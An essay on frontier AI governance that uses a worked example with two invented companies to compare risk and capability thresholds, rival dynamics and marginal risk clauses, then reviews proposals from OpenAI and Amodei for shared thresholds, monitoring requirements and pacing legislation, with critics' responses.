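Most gates are based on what a model can do. A more direct rule would set a limit on harm, for example that releasing a model must not raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack by more than a certain amount.

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared risk thresholds with capability thresholds in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They considered risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They thought regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable.

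Alder, an invented company with no rivals, has a new model that has a dangerous capability with probability *p*. If the model has the capability, releasing it now would cause an expected harm of 300 units, so the expected harm before anyone knows is 300*p*. Waiting for better safeguards would prevent this harm but result in a loss of 8 units.

Alder should wait if 300*p* is greater than 8, or *p* is greater than about 2.7%. When the possible harm is much larger than the cost of delay, even a small chance of that harm justifies waiting. This is one reason why a company may restrict a model merely because it can't rule out a capability.

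Alder can use capability tests in a laboratory to reduce its uncertainty about *p*. But the figure of 300 depends on what attackers and defenders would do, and Alder can't resolve its uncertainty about future attackers in a laboratory. If the true figure were 30, Alder should wait only if *p* was above 27%, while a figure of 3,000 would lower that cutoff to 0.27%. A risk threshold would require Alder to estimate both *p* and this figure.

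A capability threshold still depends on the second estimate, though. Whoever set the threshold had to guess at it, and that guess becomes outdated as defences improve or more people gain access to AI. The choice is partly between making that judgement once, in advance, and making it again for each model.

Some companies have moved towards standards based on risk. Google DeepMind now defines its misuse levels by expected harm, and Anthropic recommends making a "strong argument" that a catastrophe won't become significantly more likely. Such standards leave room for better evidence and for safeguards that nobody has invented yet. The drawback, as Anthropic admits, is that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment.

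### What a rival changes

Now suppose Alder has a rival, Birch, with a similar model and the same cost of delay. If both companies release, the expected harm is still 300*p*. If Birch releases and Alder waits, most people who want dangerous help can get it from Birch, so Alder's delay prevents only a fifth of the harm, or 60*p*. Each company tries to minimise the total of all harm and all delay costs.

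| Situation | Harm prevented | Cost of waiting | Worth waiting if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder has no rival | 300*p* | 8 | 2.7% |
| Birch releases whatever Alder does | 60*p* | 8 | 13.3% |
| Both companies wait | 300*p* | 16 | 5.3% |

If *p* is between 5.3% and 13.3%, both companies should wait, but neither should wait alone. At 10%, for instance, the expected harm is 30 if both release. If only Alder waits, the harm falls to 24, but the delay adds 8, for a total of 32. If both wait, the total is 16.

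A marginal risk clause, such as OpenAI's, allows a company to use the second row instead of the first once a rival has released a dangerous model. The arithmetic supports this if the company is right about how little its own release adds. Suppose Alder believes that waiting would prevent a fifth of the harm, but it would prevent half, perhaps because Alder's model is easier to use than the rival's. The correct bar is then 8 ÷ 150, or 5.3%. At *p* = 10%, Alder would release its model, avoiding a loss of 8 units but causing 15 units of expected harm. Since Alder benefits from a low estimate of its contribution, someone else should check that estimate.

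It should also matter whether the rival has released anything. Anthropic rewrote its policy because a careful company might pause while careless ones carried on. It says this situation "has not yet arisen", but considered it likely enough to prepare for. A company that plans for the second row before it has to may make that row more likely, because its rivals will see that it doesn't intend to wait.

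The example also explains why a company might promise to wait if its rivals do, as Anthropic does in some circumstances. If Birch is already going to wait, Alder prevents all of the remaining harm, 240*p*, by waiting too, and loses 8. Alder should then wait if *p* is above 3.3%. If *p* is 10%, each company would prefer to wait as long as it could trust the other to do the same.

That result depends on companies caring about harm to everyone. At *p* = 10%, a company that counted less than a third of the harm would release even if its rival waited, because a third of 24 is 8. Getting such a company to wait would take enforcement as well as reassurance about its rival.

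Alder may still have reason to wait if its example could lead Birch to do the same. At *p* = 10%, the world is 2 units worse off if Alder waits alone than if both companies release, but 14 units better off if Birch waits too. Alder should therefore wait if it thinks there is more than a one in eight chance that Birch will follow. Amodei thinks such effects are stronger than people realise. He says companies become much more interested in a safety practice when recruits turn them down and tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. thezvi likes this effect but objects that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that even its best practices are far from adequate.

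### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI and Amodei each proposed moving the industry towards the third row of the table, in which every company waits.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. These limits would rise as people become more capable and safety techniques more trustworthy. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds.

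OpenAI's reason closely matches the example. The company says it makes important safety decisions, such as its September pause, without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Shared standards would let a company be careful without falling behind.

OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. To pass the first threshold, a company would mainly have to show that it can still monitor its models, because OpenAI has found that more capable models are harder to monitor.

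The proposal develops an essay that Jakub Pachocki published on 22 November. According to Anews, he wanted developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on how much monitoring had to improve before they crossed each threshold.

A single number would avoid many arguments about what counts as meaningful help to a novice. It would also apply before anyone had tested the model for a particular danger. But it measures general ability, so a regulator couldn't use it to determine whether Linden can help someone make a pathogen. Developers would still need their gates for biology and cybersecurity.

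Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI published, which come from its internal code, but a standard based on trust between rivals needs a measure that the rivals can check.

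OpenAI also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea" and says the details will matter a lot. An earlier OpenAI plan for regulation had a similar gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the company had described the replacement of state laws in far more detail than the threshold definitions, the measurement methods or the bodies that would assess models.

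### Amodei's proposal for legislation

Two months before this, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had argued that companies needed to slow the improvement of AI so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In Part 2, he outlines a law with five elements, which combine all three designs:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as of releasing them.
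- **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside the companies with access similar to that of employees.
- **A speed limit.** A company would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a more capable model to improve its successors.
- **Pacing.** The law would allow the authorities to block a model's training or deployment if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

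InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes the last element, which would be both a deployment and a development gate. Such a law addresses the main problem in the example, because Birch would have to wait too. It also addresses a developer's motive not to declare a crossing, since someone else would run the tests.

The waiting period is easier to apply than a gate because it only requires knowing whether a model is "more capable". Anthropic's voluntary version lasts only 14 days, though The Straits Times reports that the company may extend it. As an example of what companies can do with extra time, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems while it delayed training its next model. That number is the company's own and doesn't show how serious the issues were.

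An American law would not cover foreign developers. Amodei would restrict China's access to chips, chipmaking equipment and remote data centres, so that American companies could keep their lead while taking more care. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that domestic limits would also slow China. It suggests countries could start with domestic regulation and later expand it into an international agreement.

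Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the waiting periods in Amodei's proposal are too short to stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of the proposal's ideas but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill the company has supported would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. His criticism is of Anthropic rather than the proposed law, and the company could answer it by backing a stronger bill.

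Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models one at a time. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably work out how dangerous a future model will be, so companies might continue as before "but now with a stamp of approval". In the example, their claim is that nobody can estimate *p*. Lawmakers could respond by blocking any model whose developer can't show that it is safe. But if the tests are as poor as Westover and Sheffield believe, that rule would either block nearly every model or rely on evidence that deserves little trust.

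A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further, permanently banning AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pausing advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely.

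Only the first of those reasons depends on rivals. thezvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company took part. If he would, he and supporters of a pause mostly disagree about whether such a deal is possible. If he wouldn't, they disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much people would lose by waiting, and agreeing on a shared threshold can't resolve that.
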